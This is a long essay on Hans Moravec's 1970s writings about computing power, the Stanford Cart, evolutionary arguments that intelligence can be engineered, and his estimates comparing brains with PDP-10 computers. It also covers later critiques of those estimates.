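# Hans Moravec's essays of 1976 to 1979 on computing power and machines as humanity's successors

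## The author, the laboratory and the texts

Hans Moravec is a roboticist. As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, he wrote a few essays on how much computing power a mind needs and what would happen once machines had it. He argued that research in artificial intelligence (AI) was making poor progress mainly because its computers were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, and that falling prices could close the gap in about ten years. In a companion essay, he argued that machines that could think as well as people, a level he called human equivalence, would outcompete human beings and succeed them as the main bearers of intelligence and culture. He suggested that people might keep up by moving their minds into computers. A science fiction magazine published the companion essay in 1979, and Moravec later expanded these arguments in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

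### Moravec and the Stanford Cart

Moravec recounts in *Biography* that he was born in Kautzen, Austria, in November 1948, lived in Montreal from 1953, and built his first robot at ten out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He took a degree in mathematics at Acadia University in Nova Scotia, then a master's at the University of Western Ontario, where he wrote a thesis on a programming language for AI and built a small robot with whiskers and photoelectric eyes. He moved to Stanford in 1971 and was a research assistant in its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 1980. According to the laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence and S.A.I.L* (1976), its director was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. McCarthy and Tom Binford, a computer vision specialist, were Moravec's thesis advisors.

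Moravec had come largely because of the Stanford Cart, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera that sent pictures by radio to a computer and received steering commands the same way. His doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), recounts the Cart's history, which is mostly one of breakdowns. Mechanical engineers at Stanford built it in the early 1960s under a NASA contract, to study how an operator on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. A tape loop delayed the steering signals by two and a half seconds to imitate the round trip. The AI laboratory then took over the Cart free of charge, without its video and control electronics. One student spent over two years restoring it and got it to follow a white line some of the time. Another rebuilt the control link so badly that the Cart moved in the opposite direction to its commands one time in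 three. Moravec repaired the link, drove the Cart around the building for visitors to a 1973 conference, and shortly afterwards ran it off the edge of a ramp, spilling battery acid into the electronics. Trouble with the video transmitter alone set him back nine months. McCarthy agreed to pay about $4,000 for a new one if Moravec first showed he could do computer vision, and Moravec wrote the necessary program in a month.

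Steering around obstacles was harder than following a line, because the computer had to work out how far away things were. Moravec first tried having it track features of the scene as the Cart rolled forward and deduce their distances from how they shifted in the picture. Tracking errors gave the program a wrong answer 10 to 20 percent of the time, far too often for a journey of tens of steps. He got the idea for a remedy from lizards he kept in a terrarium. Before pouncing on a fly, a lizard would fix one eye on it and sway its head slowly from side to side, so Moravec built a motorized slide that moved the Cart's camera in the same way.

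The finished 1979 program compared views from different camera positions, located a few dozen corners of objects in three dimensions and planned a path around them, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. The Cart then rolled about a meter, stopped and took new pictures. Moravec's *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* gives its speed as one meter every ten to fifteen minutes. It completed several 20-meter indoor courses, making the three or four swerves needed, in about five hours each. Outdoors it avoided two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec blamed the collision largely on harsh light and on shadows that shifted as the Cart slowly advanced.

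That last detail helps explain why he cared so much about speed, because a faster computer would have left the shadows less time to move. But the Cart is mixed evidence for the view that computing power was what AI lacked. The project spent years on radio parts and poor wiring, and a sliding camera made obstacle avoidance work on much the same computers as before.

### The PDP-10 and the AI of the mid-1970s

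The computer at the other end of the radio link was a PDP-10, a mainframe from the Digital Equipment Corporation. It had become the standard machine of AI laboratories partly because its designers had planned for time sharing, in which many users work on one computer at once, and for the unusual programming languages that AI researchers favored. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the essay that went to the science fiction magazine, Moravec (1976) used the KA-10, an early model, as his unit of comparison. It executed about a million instructions a second, and its main memory held 9.4 million bits, a little over one megabyte. A new KA-10 system cost about half a million dollars, though in *Robot Predictions Evolution* Moravec (2004) remembered the laboratory's machines of the 1970s as "million dollar computers". The largest scientific computers of the day ran about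 a hundred times as fast and sold for around ten million dollars. Moravec criticized AI researchers for not using the best hardware available.

Time sharing left each researcher with about a tenth of the machine's computing power, by Moravec's estimate, and writing in a convenient high-level language instead of machine code reduced that by another factor of ten.

What could programs do on such computers? Moravec opened the magazine essay with a short survey, and it is a fair picture of a field with some narrow successes:

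- Arthur Samuel's checkers program could occasionally beat champions.
- Chess programs played at the level of a good amateur. In March 1977 one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against players ranked just below master.
- A system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the product of ten years' work, did symbolic algebra, trigonometry and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those subjects.
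- Some programs understood typed English, if the grammar and vocabulary were restricted, and others could interpret spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words.
- In vision, a program might decide whether or not there was a screw on the end of a shaft.

The chess result suited his argument well because the winning program ran on a Control Data Cyber-176, about 20 times as fast as the computers that had played chess before. But the failures mattered more to him. Computers did worst at what people do without effort, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning. Moravec thought the reason was speed, and wrote that the machines were still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for such work.

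He offered his own research as the practical example. A large program needed several minutes to process each picture from the Cart. To find out whether a change had helped, he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours. Some promising ideas, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, needed little new programming, but he could not reasonably try them because a test run would have taken days or weeks.

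### The 1976 essay and its date

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) first set out his argument about computing at length. He used "raw power" to mean the amount of computing that a machine or a brain does per second. He thanked his helpers in "carefully randomized order", in a list that includes McCarthy, *Scientific American*, the laboratory's KA-10 and HAL-9000, the computer in the film *2001*.

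The essay has six sections. In the first three, Moravec surveys intelligence in animals, compares computers with nervous systems, and projects the price of electronics. Sections four and five, which fill 18 of the 39 pages, are an engineering proposal. Moravec reasoned that because one affordable processor was far too weak, a thousand or even a million should be connected. He thought the difficulty was in letting any processor send a message to any other without delay.

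Moravec's solution extended a design by the computer scientist K. E. Batcher for circuits that sort numbers. Every processor sends out a message labeled with a destination and a priority. The network sorts the messages by destination, with the most urgent first in each group, and merges in one blank message for each processor. It then swaps the contents of each blank with those of the most urgent message for the same destination. A second sort carries the filled blanks to the receivers and returns the original messages to their senders. A returned blank means that the message was delivered, and a sender that gets its own message back has to try again. The scheme was appealing because the hardware needed per processor grew slowly, from about 4 chip packages in a system of 1,024 processors to just under 13 in a system of a million. Moravec expected a thousand processors to be enough for human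 equivalence, if each was big and fast enough. He was less sure of the software, which he called "only partly baked". In October 1979 he published a paper on the network in *IEEE Transactions on Computers*.

In the sixth and last section, "Bombast", Moravec complained about how his colleagues did AI. He thought they had stopped talking about the shortage of computing power partly for fear of losing funds, and that too many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics when it needed experiments and bigger machines. He expected better programs to help improve themselves, and he put hardware for human equivalence within reach in a decade. He treated both as good news for a struggling research field. He did not forecast anywhere in the essay that machines would displace people, or ask how such machines would affect everyone else.

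The surviving text of "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" is dated 12 May 1976 and cites articles from January, February and March of that year, so the date of May 1975 in *Publications*, Moravec's list of his works, cannot be right for this version. The text also cites a June 1976 IBM report by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Either Moravec knew of the report before it came out or he touched up his text after May. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a skeptical reply in a computer file dated 29 May, independently supports the 1976 date.

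The ideas may well be older than the text. In 2004 Moravec recalled first writing the argument up in 1974, with a chart of falling transistor prices, and the publication list includes an informal report from June 1974 called "Locomotion, Vision and Intelligence". His memory of the details was imperfect, since he recalled that a pocket calculator cost $5 by 1974, whereas the chart in the 1976 essay puts the $5 calculator in 1976. The entry for 1975 could reflect an intermediate draft, or it could be a mistake.

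### The Analog essay and its relatives

The companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, introduces succession, the replacement of human beings by machines. *Analog*, an American magazine of science fiction and popular science, printed it in February 1979 (vol. 99, no. 2, pp. 59–84). The text Moravec has put online is a manuscript headed with two dates, 21 July 1976 and "this version 1978", and the magazine's wording may differ. To compare the two, readers can look for the scan of the issue that Author Wars' *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact, February 1979* lists at the Luminist archive.

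Much of the manuscript repeats the 1976 essay word for word, but Moravec adapted it for a general audience. He condensed the two engineering sections into one and referred readers who wanted the details to the earlier essay, by then a Stanford memo "to be published". He moved the complaint about the shortage of computing from the end to the beginning and left out the attack on colleagues who wanted AI to be like physics. He also made one forecast more cautious. In 1976 he had been confident that engineers could match natural intelligence "in short order", but in the later version he predicted it would take them about as long as other technological accomplishments had taken.

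The last section, "The Future", is new. In it Moravec assumed that his projections were correct and asked what would happen next. Thinking machines would become cheap and expand into space, and the human share of civilization would dwindle. He then described a surgical procedure for transferring a mind from brain to computer, and finally the merging of many minds into one. He had a serious interest in space, and in the same years he was publishing on skyhooks, long orbiting cables that could lift cargo off a planet or moon.

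We cannot tell from the 1978 manuscript whether Moravec already had all these ideas in July 1976. He had plainly revised the text by 1978, since the Minnesota chess tournament took place eight months after the first date. In a third text, *Intelligent Machines*, subtitled "How to get there from here and What to do afterwards" and dated 3 September 1977, Moravec (1977) described the work as an "amalgam" of the two essays. In its introduction he promises a sixth part on the implications of intelligent machines, which are to be the final step in "a revolution in the nature of life". The 1976 essay has nothing like this, so that part very probably came from the companion essay. Moravec had therefore reached the idea of succession by September 1977 at the latest, and possibly within ten weeks of finishing the essay on raw power.

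He also wrote a version for readers interested in space travel, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978). He began it with the same history as the Analog essay but told it more bluntly, remarking that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas". The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle published it in January 1982 in the second volume of the anthology *The Endless Frontier*. By then Moravec had finished his doctorate and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directed a laboratory for mobile robots until 2005.

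## The argument from animal evolution that intelligence can be built

Before comparing computers with brains, Moravec wanted to show that intelligence was something engineers could reasonably hope to make. He found his evidence in zoology. The 1976 essay and the Analog essay both begin with a tour of clever animals, from which Moravec concluded that intelligence is "easier to construct than is sometimes assumed". His argument has four premises:

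1. Intelligence evolved separately in several lines of animals.
2. Evolution works by trial and error, with limited time and materials.
3. If such a process can produce something, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult.
4. Human technology develops new abilities much faster than evolution does.

Moravec concluded that people should be able to build intelligence in about as long as their other technological accomplishments have taken. In 1976 he drew this conclusion more or less directly from the animals. He stated the link between what evolves and what people can design only in the Analog version, which is the better argument because an engineer learns little from the existence of clever animals without that link.

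His main evidence for separate origins was the cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. He traced them and us to a common ancestor that lived about a billion years ago and resembled a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Cephalopods have since evolved large brains and good eyes that are built differently from ours. The optic nerve joins the retina from behind, so the eye has no blind spot, and the brain forms a ring around the esophagus. Moravec described a film in which an octopus comes across a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl and goes back to its den several times. Finally it comes out, wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

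His other main case was birds, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. He reported that most birds beat all mammals except the higher primates on certain learning tests. In mammals, these learning abilities increase with the size of the cerebral cortex, but birds rely on other parts of the brain.

### Building in stages

To explain how trial and error could produce something as complicated as a brain, Moravec pointed to the number of trials a search requires. Suppose a design involves thirty choices, each between two options. Trying every combination means examining 2^30 designs, or about 1.07 billion, and each further choice doubles that number. If the choices instead fall into three groups of ten, and the designer can settle each group separately, each group has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so the three together need only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 trials.

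Someone also has to plan how the groups fit together, so Moravec added a term that grows exponentially with the number of stages. If we take this term to be 2^3 = 8, the total is 3,080 trials, about 350,000 times less than a billion. Because of the planning term, dividing the work more finely reduces the total only up to a point. Six groups of five choices would need 6 × 32 + 2^6 = 256 trials, but with thirty groups of one choice each, the planning alone would take a billion.

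Something built in stages from smaller parts will use more parts than the best possible design and be less efficient. Moravec thought animals were built this way. Atoms formed amino acids, which formed proteins, then cells, organs and whole animals. In two billion years, this process had turned lifeless matter into a technological civilization.

The saving requires some way to tell a good component from a bad one before the rest of the design exists, a condition Moravec did not discuss. Natural selection can do this only if each intermediate stage helps an animal survive and breed. Engineers can test a component on its own if they know what it is for, but it is far from obvious what the components of a mind are.

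### The airplane and the year 2010

Moravec's example of technology overtaking evolution was flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and within a few decades of the first successful airplanes people had far surpassed them. He expected the same to happen with intelligence, and thought people would develop it faster than evolution had because they can exchange ideas and predict the outcome of simple situations.

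The analogy with flight is good evidence that engineers can match a natural example without copying it closely, but poor evidence about how long that will take. People had watched birds throughout history before anyone built an airplane, and Moravec's "few decades" begin only after the first successes, a point AI had not reached. He attributed the long wait to a lack of power, writing that Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled but that with enough power "a shingle will fly". The existence of birds does not support his further claim that a lack of computing power was holding AI back.

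In the Endless Frontier essay, Moravec used the pace of evolution to estimate when intelligent machines would arrive. He counted 300 million years from the first neuron to the worm, another 300 million from worms to "dumb vertebrates", and 300 million more from those to humans. Technology, he wrote, had produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines by 1980". By this reckoning, thirty years of engineering matched 300 million years of evolution, and another thirty years would bring "truly smart machines by 2010".

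This is the weakest argument in the essays. Moravec chose the milestones himself, and the 1980 one was still in the future when he wrote. The steps are also not clearly equal, since a chart in the same essay puts vertebrates at about 640 million years ago, which would make the last step twice as long as he needed. He also gave no reason why the two histories should keep to a fixed ratio. After 2010 had passed, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on evolutionary arguments, including Moravec's, still treated human-level AI as a prospect for later in the century.

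### Did intelligence evolve separately?

Moravec's claim about birds has held up well, and it was bolder than he made it sound. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten had concluded that birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor, and that view dominated the field for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

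Recent work on embryos favors separate origins. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, sensory information passes along a chain of three kinds of nerve cell. The first receives it from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The second combines it with other information, and the third sends the result out. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a marker that labels newly forming cells, and compared the order in which the cells formed with the order already known in mice. The chains formed in a different order and grew from different parts of the embryo, so the researchers concluded that they had evolved separately and come to work alike. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different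 developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo likened the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, a comparison that would have suited Moravec.

The separation is only partial. The same study found that inhibitory cells are much alike in birds and mammals, and Quanta Magazine describes a companion study that found shared stretches of DNA that influence how both kinds of brain develop. Specialists still disagree about how much of Karten's view holds. The experiments also concern sensory circuits rather than planning or reasoning.

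Moravec's example was the crow's sense of number, which he said extends to seven, against our three or four. *Investigating Menzerath's law in crows and humans during cued vocal 'counting'* describes an impressive feat by three carrion crows, which learned to look at a numeral on a screen, make that number of calls and then peck an "enter key". But a sense of number is doubtful evidence of separate evolution, because *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* treats the rough estimation of quantity as a very old ability, present in fish and insects as well as birds and mammals.

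Birds also undermine Moravec's habit of judging animals' intelligence by brain size. He argued that since chimpanzees and gorillas could learn some sign language with brains a third or half the size of a human's, animals with larger brains should be able to do something similar. But the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same as a chimp with a 400-gram brain".

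Octopuses and their relatives are still the best evidence that intelligence can evolve independently. Their last common ancestor with us lived over 500 million years ago, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, which also reports that they show tool use, navigation, problem solving and, in some octopuses, play. According to *Time in mind*, cuttlefish can remember where and under what conditions they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure that mammals use for such memories.

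Moravec was badly wrong about the giant squid. He suggested that its brain might be up to twenty times as big as ours, and that it "might be as clever as whales". Twenty human brains would fill about 26 liters. *Mismatch between the eye and the optic lobe in the giant squid* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan of one of the animal's two optic lobes, which are major parts of its brain. The lobe fit in a 50-milliliter tube. The squid was small for its species, at about four meters long, but a larger one could hardly make up the difference. The inner part of the lobe, which controls patterns on the skin, was poorly developed, and the researchers concluded that the giant squid's brain had not evolved to handle complex tasks as well as the brains of shallow-water species.

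Moravec's advisor McCarthy was already skeptical of the squid example in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He wondered whether Moravec's question about what giant squid might be capable of was rhetorical, and he wanted evidence that deep-sea squid used their lights to communicate. Liu and colleagues report only simple flashing and flickering in giant squid and their near relatives. Squid and cuttlefish in general do signal to one another with body patterns, though, especially when mating.

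Moravec wrote that dolphins were as good as people at many kinds of problem solving "and perhaps at language", relying partly on popular books, but no later evidence has supported this. He was more accurate about elephants. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that found them comparable to the great apes in tool use, number sense, empathy and recognizing themselves in mirrors. Dolphins and elephants started out with the same basic mammalian brain as we did, so they are weaker evidence than octopuses or birds. McCarthy also objected to Moravec's remark that modern man was "probably not" the most individually intelligent animal, which became "perhaps not" in the Analog version.

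These animals may not share one thing called intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that researchers look for human abilities in other species and then report that "intelligence" has evolved again. They ask why, if crows are "feathered apes", nobody calls humans wingless crows. They think an animal's mental abilities are inseparable from how it senses and moves, so an octopus and a crow may have solved quite different problems. If they are right, Moravec's survey shows that evolution can readily produce many kinds of flexible behavior, but not that it can easily produce the human kind, which he wanted to build.

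### From what evolved to what people can design

McCarthy also questioned what engineers can learn from evolution. Moravec had written that nerve nets must have overwhelming advantages, since every animal of more than a few cells has them. McCarthy called this fallacious if meant as an argument for neural nets in general, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He acknowledged that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones, and the passage does make that comparison.

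This is a sound objection to copying the brain merely because animals have one. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that engineers can match what evolved, since engineers have more ways to succeed if they can try designs that evolution could not. But the Analog essay also contains a stronger claim, that we should not expect to find anything in nature that our technology cannot build. Taken literally, that was false, since nobody in 1978 could build a housefly. It is plausible only if "our technology" includes future technology, in which case it gives no date by which we could build such things.

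McCarthy also argued that most of the two billion years had apparently gone into the lower levels of life, perhaps even single cells before the origin of sex. Two billion years is therefore a poor measure of how hard intelligence is. This may help Moravec's argument, because it means brains evolved in less time. Shulman and Bostrom similarly note that engineers can run computers on electricity without reinventing the chemistry that powers a cell. McCarthy agreed with what he called "the general optimism".

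### The observer-selection objection

Neither man raised the objection at the center of Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Anyone able to ask whether intelligence was likely to evolve must live where it did, so we cannot infer the answer from our own existence. If workable designs for intelligence were so rare that evolution found one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, and so would the inhabitants of a universe where intelligence arose on most planets with life.

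Separate origins of intelligence avoid part of the problem. Observers must find one line of descent that leads to themselves, but they need not also find clever octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the point with echolocation, which people did not need in order to evolve. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1 percent or on all of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as probable as the first. Similarly, octopuses, crows and elephants are evidence that learning, memory and tool use are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

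This reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption, we should also favor theories on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads has a probability of 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails. The Self-Indication Assumption makes tails a hundred times more likely before you check your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

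Applied to evolution, the second assumption strongly favors a universe where intelligence arises easily, before anyone has looked at a single animal. Some people will find it suspicious to get so much from so little evidence. Moravec's zoology therefore matters mainly to those who reject that assumption, and for them it leaves several gaps:

- No other living species has human-level abilities, so the hard part could lie between a crow and a person. Humans may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche first.
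- The brains of octopuses or crows might work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot easily be adapted to other tasks.
- All these animals inherited neurons, and perhaps some obscure but vital mechanism, from a common ancestor. There is some evidence, cited in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, that central nervous systems arose separately in our line and in the one that includes mollusks, but that still leaves the neuron itself.

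The timing of evolution gives Moravec's argument a little support on the gap between animals and people. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, and the chance of completing n such steps within a time t grows roughly as t^n. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about four-fifths of the planet's habitable life. If it had needed seven hard steps, only about 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the planets where intelligence evolved would have had it this early. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Less favorably for Moravec, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that such a late arrival suggests intelligence is unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

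Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers would still have to match what evolution did. They could in principle rerun evolution inside a computer, but Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of the world's nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16, and a century of continued progress would not have closed the gap. Shortcuts could reduce the requirement greatly, perhaps by 5 or 25 powers of ten, but nobody knew by how much. Moravec never proposed such a rerun. He expected engineers to find a much shorter route than evolution took, and he based this on the record of technology, not on the evidence from animals.

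## Measuring a brain against a computer

Moravec argued that people could build intelligence, then asked how much computing it would take. In both essays, he estimated that a human brain has about a million times the processing power of a PDP-10. He calculated this once by comparing human vision with a program that processes pictures, and again by using information theory to rate both brains and computers in bits per second. The two calculations agree less well than he suggested. If they had reached the same number, that would have been good evidence for the million-fold gap, because they start from different facts.

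### The estimate from vision

The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, was one of the few parts of a nervous system that biologists understood in detail. Its cells process images in simple ways, such as finding edges and detecting motion. Moravec's programs processed television pictures in similar ways, so he could work out how long a PDP-10 would need to match the eye and the visual part of the brain.

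Moravec began with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers, and treated each fiber as one point in a picture. He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, with each layer of cells applying one simple operation to the whole picture. He wrote that the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one operation, so he counted a thousand operations per picture. The eye can process about ten pictures a second. By this estimate, human vision performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points.

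In the 1976 essay, Moravec used a measured time for the computer. A tightly hand-coded operation, such as subtracting the local average from each point, took a PDP-10 at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a million would take 160 seconds. Human vision was thus 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast. Because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, Moravec reduced this figure by "an order of magnitude", without saying why he chose a factor of ten, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

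This figure is for vision alone. In the Endless Frontier essay, Moravec took the visual cortex to be about ten percent of the brain, so without the tenfold discount the whole brain would need 16 million PDP-10s. The figure for vision therefore fits the estimate of a million for the whole brain only if the discount is applied. In the same essay, he wrote that 10,000 operations a second come to 3 million an hour. The correct total is 36 million, so he either made a slip or applied the discount without saying so.

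The thousand layers are the weakest part of the estimate. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from *Mind Children*, gives the thickness of the retina as half a millimeter. Even if the retina fits ten operations into that depth, a thousand would need five centimeters, and the cortex is only a few millimeters thick. Moravec may have meant the combined depth of all the visual areas a signal passes through, but he did not say so.

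### Compute energy and compute power

Moravec also wanted a measure that would apply to any system. He reasoned that a system that computes a lot changes in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a stationary rock is easy to predict. He accepted that this puts the amount of computing "in the mind of the beholder". For example, a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 at fixed intervals is predictable to an adult but might be informative to a young child.

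To make the idea exact, suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely. Moravec called the information in that change its compute energy, measured in bits:

CE = log2 N

Dividing by the time t that the change takes gives the compute power, in bits per second:

CP = log2 N / t

A device with eight equally likely next states has a compute energy of log2 8, or 3 bits. If it changes state ten times a second, its compute power is 30 bits a second. When some next states are likelier than others, compute energy is the sum of −p log2 p over all of them, where p is the probability of each, and the result is lower. A completely predictable system scores zero. The scores of independent machines add up, and doubling a machine's speed doubles its compute power.

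Moravec also measured compute energy over the long run by counting every state a system could ever reach. A computer's compute energy in this sense is roughly the size of its memory. He compared compute energy and compute power to the energy and power of a battery, which can deliver a strong current and still run down quickly.

Moravec rated the PDP-10 by counting the different instructions it could execute at each step. An instruction combined one of 2^5 commands, one of 2^4 accumulators (fast stores for the numbers in use) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possible instructions, or 27 bits. The machine executed one instruction every microsecond, so he rated it at 27 million bits a second.

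He considered this an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions have the same result. To correct for this, he assumed that the order of instructions never matters. The machine executes a million instructions a second, which can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a million). Dividing the number of possible sequences by this factorial means subtracting its logarithm, about 18.5 million bits, which leaves 8.5 million bits a second. A disk drive would add less than a million more, so Moravec took 10 million bits a second as the maximum for a typical AI laboratory's computer.

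The correction is rough, because order often does matter in a program and the result depends on the period chosen. The same method gives 11.8 million bits a second for a period of a tenth of a second and 5.2 million for a period of ten seconds.

Time sharing and a high-level language left each researcher with about a hundredth of the maximum, and Moravec thought that an interpreter, which translates a program piece by piece as it runs, might reduce that share to 10,000 bits a second. Part of this loss arises because compilers and interpreters turn each command into a stock sequence of machine instructions, which makes the machine's behavior more predictable and so lowers its power by his measure.

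Moravec assumed that the brain computes with its neurons and their connections, rather than with molecules inside the cells, and that it uses its neurons fairly efficiently. He treated each neuron as a switch, either firing or not, that can change about a thousand times a second. A brain with 40 billion neurons has 2^(40 billion) possible next states, which is a compute energy of 40 billion bits. At a thousand changes a second, that gives 40 trillion bits a second.

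He called this "about a million times the maximum power of the KA-10". That is fair if the maximum is 27 million bits a second, which gives a ratio of 1.5 million, but his corrected figure of 8.5 million gives a ratio of 4.7 million. He was also inconsistent about the brain. Earlier in both essays he gave animals of near-human intelligence a hundred billion neurons, which would raise the ratio to almost 12 million. Moravec described his calculations as crude, and errors of this size would not have troubled him. The definition of compute power has more serious problems.

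### What compute power leaves out

A system can be unpredictable without doing anything useful. If 400,000 electronic switches each flipped at random every ten nanoseconds, each would produce 100 million bits a second. Together they would produce 40 trillion, which equals Moravec's figure for the brain. His general formula does not solve this problem, because it gives the highest score when all next states are equally likely, as they are with noise.

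Under Moravec's measure, a computer printing the digits of pi has no compute power for anyone who already knows them. Moravec accepted this in the Endless Frontier essay, where he wrote that if you could predict a calculator's answers by mental arithmetic, it "might as well be a rock". But someone deciding how big a computer to buy needs a measure that does not change with the observer's knowledge.

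The measure also captures little of how animals differ. Moravec gave every neuron the same thousand bits a second, which amounts to ranking animals by their number of neurons. His chart puts a slug at about a million bits a second, a bee at a billion and a sperm whale above a human being. It puts a living sponge at about 100,000, the equivalent of a hundred neurons, although sponges have none.

Another difficulty is that Moravec treated the brain and the computer differently. He considered "the space of all possible interconnections" of the brain's 40 billion neurons and compared it to the space of all possible programs for a computer. But a brain has only one set of connections at a time. Its next state depends heavily on its present state and on sensory input, so it cannot jump to just any of 2^(40 billion) patterns.

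The PDP-10, however, could only execute its instructions. Moravec knew that this lowered its rating, so he calculated what it would be if engineers could rewire the machine for each task. A processor made of 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds would have a compute power of 10^12 bits a second, a fortieth of the brain's. Most of the million-fold gap comes from rating the brain by its possible wirings and the computer by its instruction set. In the Endless Frontier essay, he put the gain from rewiring at only about a thousand times, which would leave the computer about 4,000 times short of the brain. He did not explain the change. In the Analog essay, he suggested that the rearranged parts of "perhaps only one" PDP-10 could match human vision.

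Moravec defended this as a comparison between what nature had to work with and what a programmer has to work with. Writing a program takes days, whereas building a circuit for the same job may take months, so it was reasonable to count only programs on the computer's side. But that does not justify crediting one brain with every wiring that evolution might have tried. The argument also leaves unclear which rearrangements should count. Moravec himself noted that counting the ways of rearranging a PDP-10's atoms would make its compute power "astronomical".

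Applying his general formula to the brain would also shrink the gap. If an average neuron fires once a second, it is almost certain to be silent in any given millisecond, so it yields about 11 bits a second instead of 1,000. The whole brain would then yield less than half a trillion bits a second, about 54,000 times the corrected figure for the PDP-10.

### Energy efficiency

Moravec used the same scores to compare how efficiently brains and computers use energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for each bit, which rises with temperature because a signal must stand out from the random motion of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, 40 trillion bits a second require at least 1.15 × 10^-7 watts. Moravec thought the brain ran on about 40 watts, which made its efficiency roughly 10^-8 of the physical limit. The KA-10 used 10 kilowatts to produce 8.5 million bits a second, so its efficiency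 was about 10^-18 of the limit.

Individual circuits did much better than whole computers. A standard logic gate of the time switched in ten nanoseconds and used a thousandth of a watt, for an efficiency of 10^-10. Moravec concluded that it was only a hundred times worse than a neuron, though the difference was only tenfold before he rounded the figures. He rated a newer design, integrated injection logic, as equal to neurons. He rated Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work at about four degrees above absolute zero, as a thousand times better than neurons, although on Earth their refrigerator would use a hundred times as much energy as the circuits.

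Moravec inferred that the problem was how computers were organized, not their components. He thought a million injection-logic gates or ten thousand Josephson junctions, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could behave like a human nervous system while using no more power than a brain. But nobody knew how to connect them, and he did not expect anyone to find out within a few years. He therefore thought the quickest way to human equivalence was probably to run programs written in high-level languages on much more powerful general-purpose computers.

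These comparisons count every flip of a switch as computing, so they have the same problem with noise. Later work has also revised the physics and the biology. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He explains that the minimum energy applies to erasing a bit, and that in theory a computer can do very complicated work while erasing hardly any bits. Most estimates he found put the brain's power use at 10 to 20 watts, at most half of Moravec's figure. At 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, far more than the 40 trillion Moravec thought it produced.

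### Moravec's later estimates

In 2004, Moravec recalled that his first estimate for the brain was a trillion instructions a second, equal to the combined speed of a million PDP-10s. He remembered other people thinking this horribly pessimistic, since AI researchers' computers ran at only a million instructions a second.

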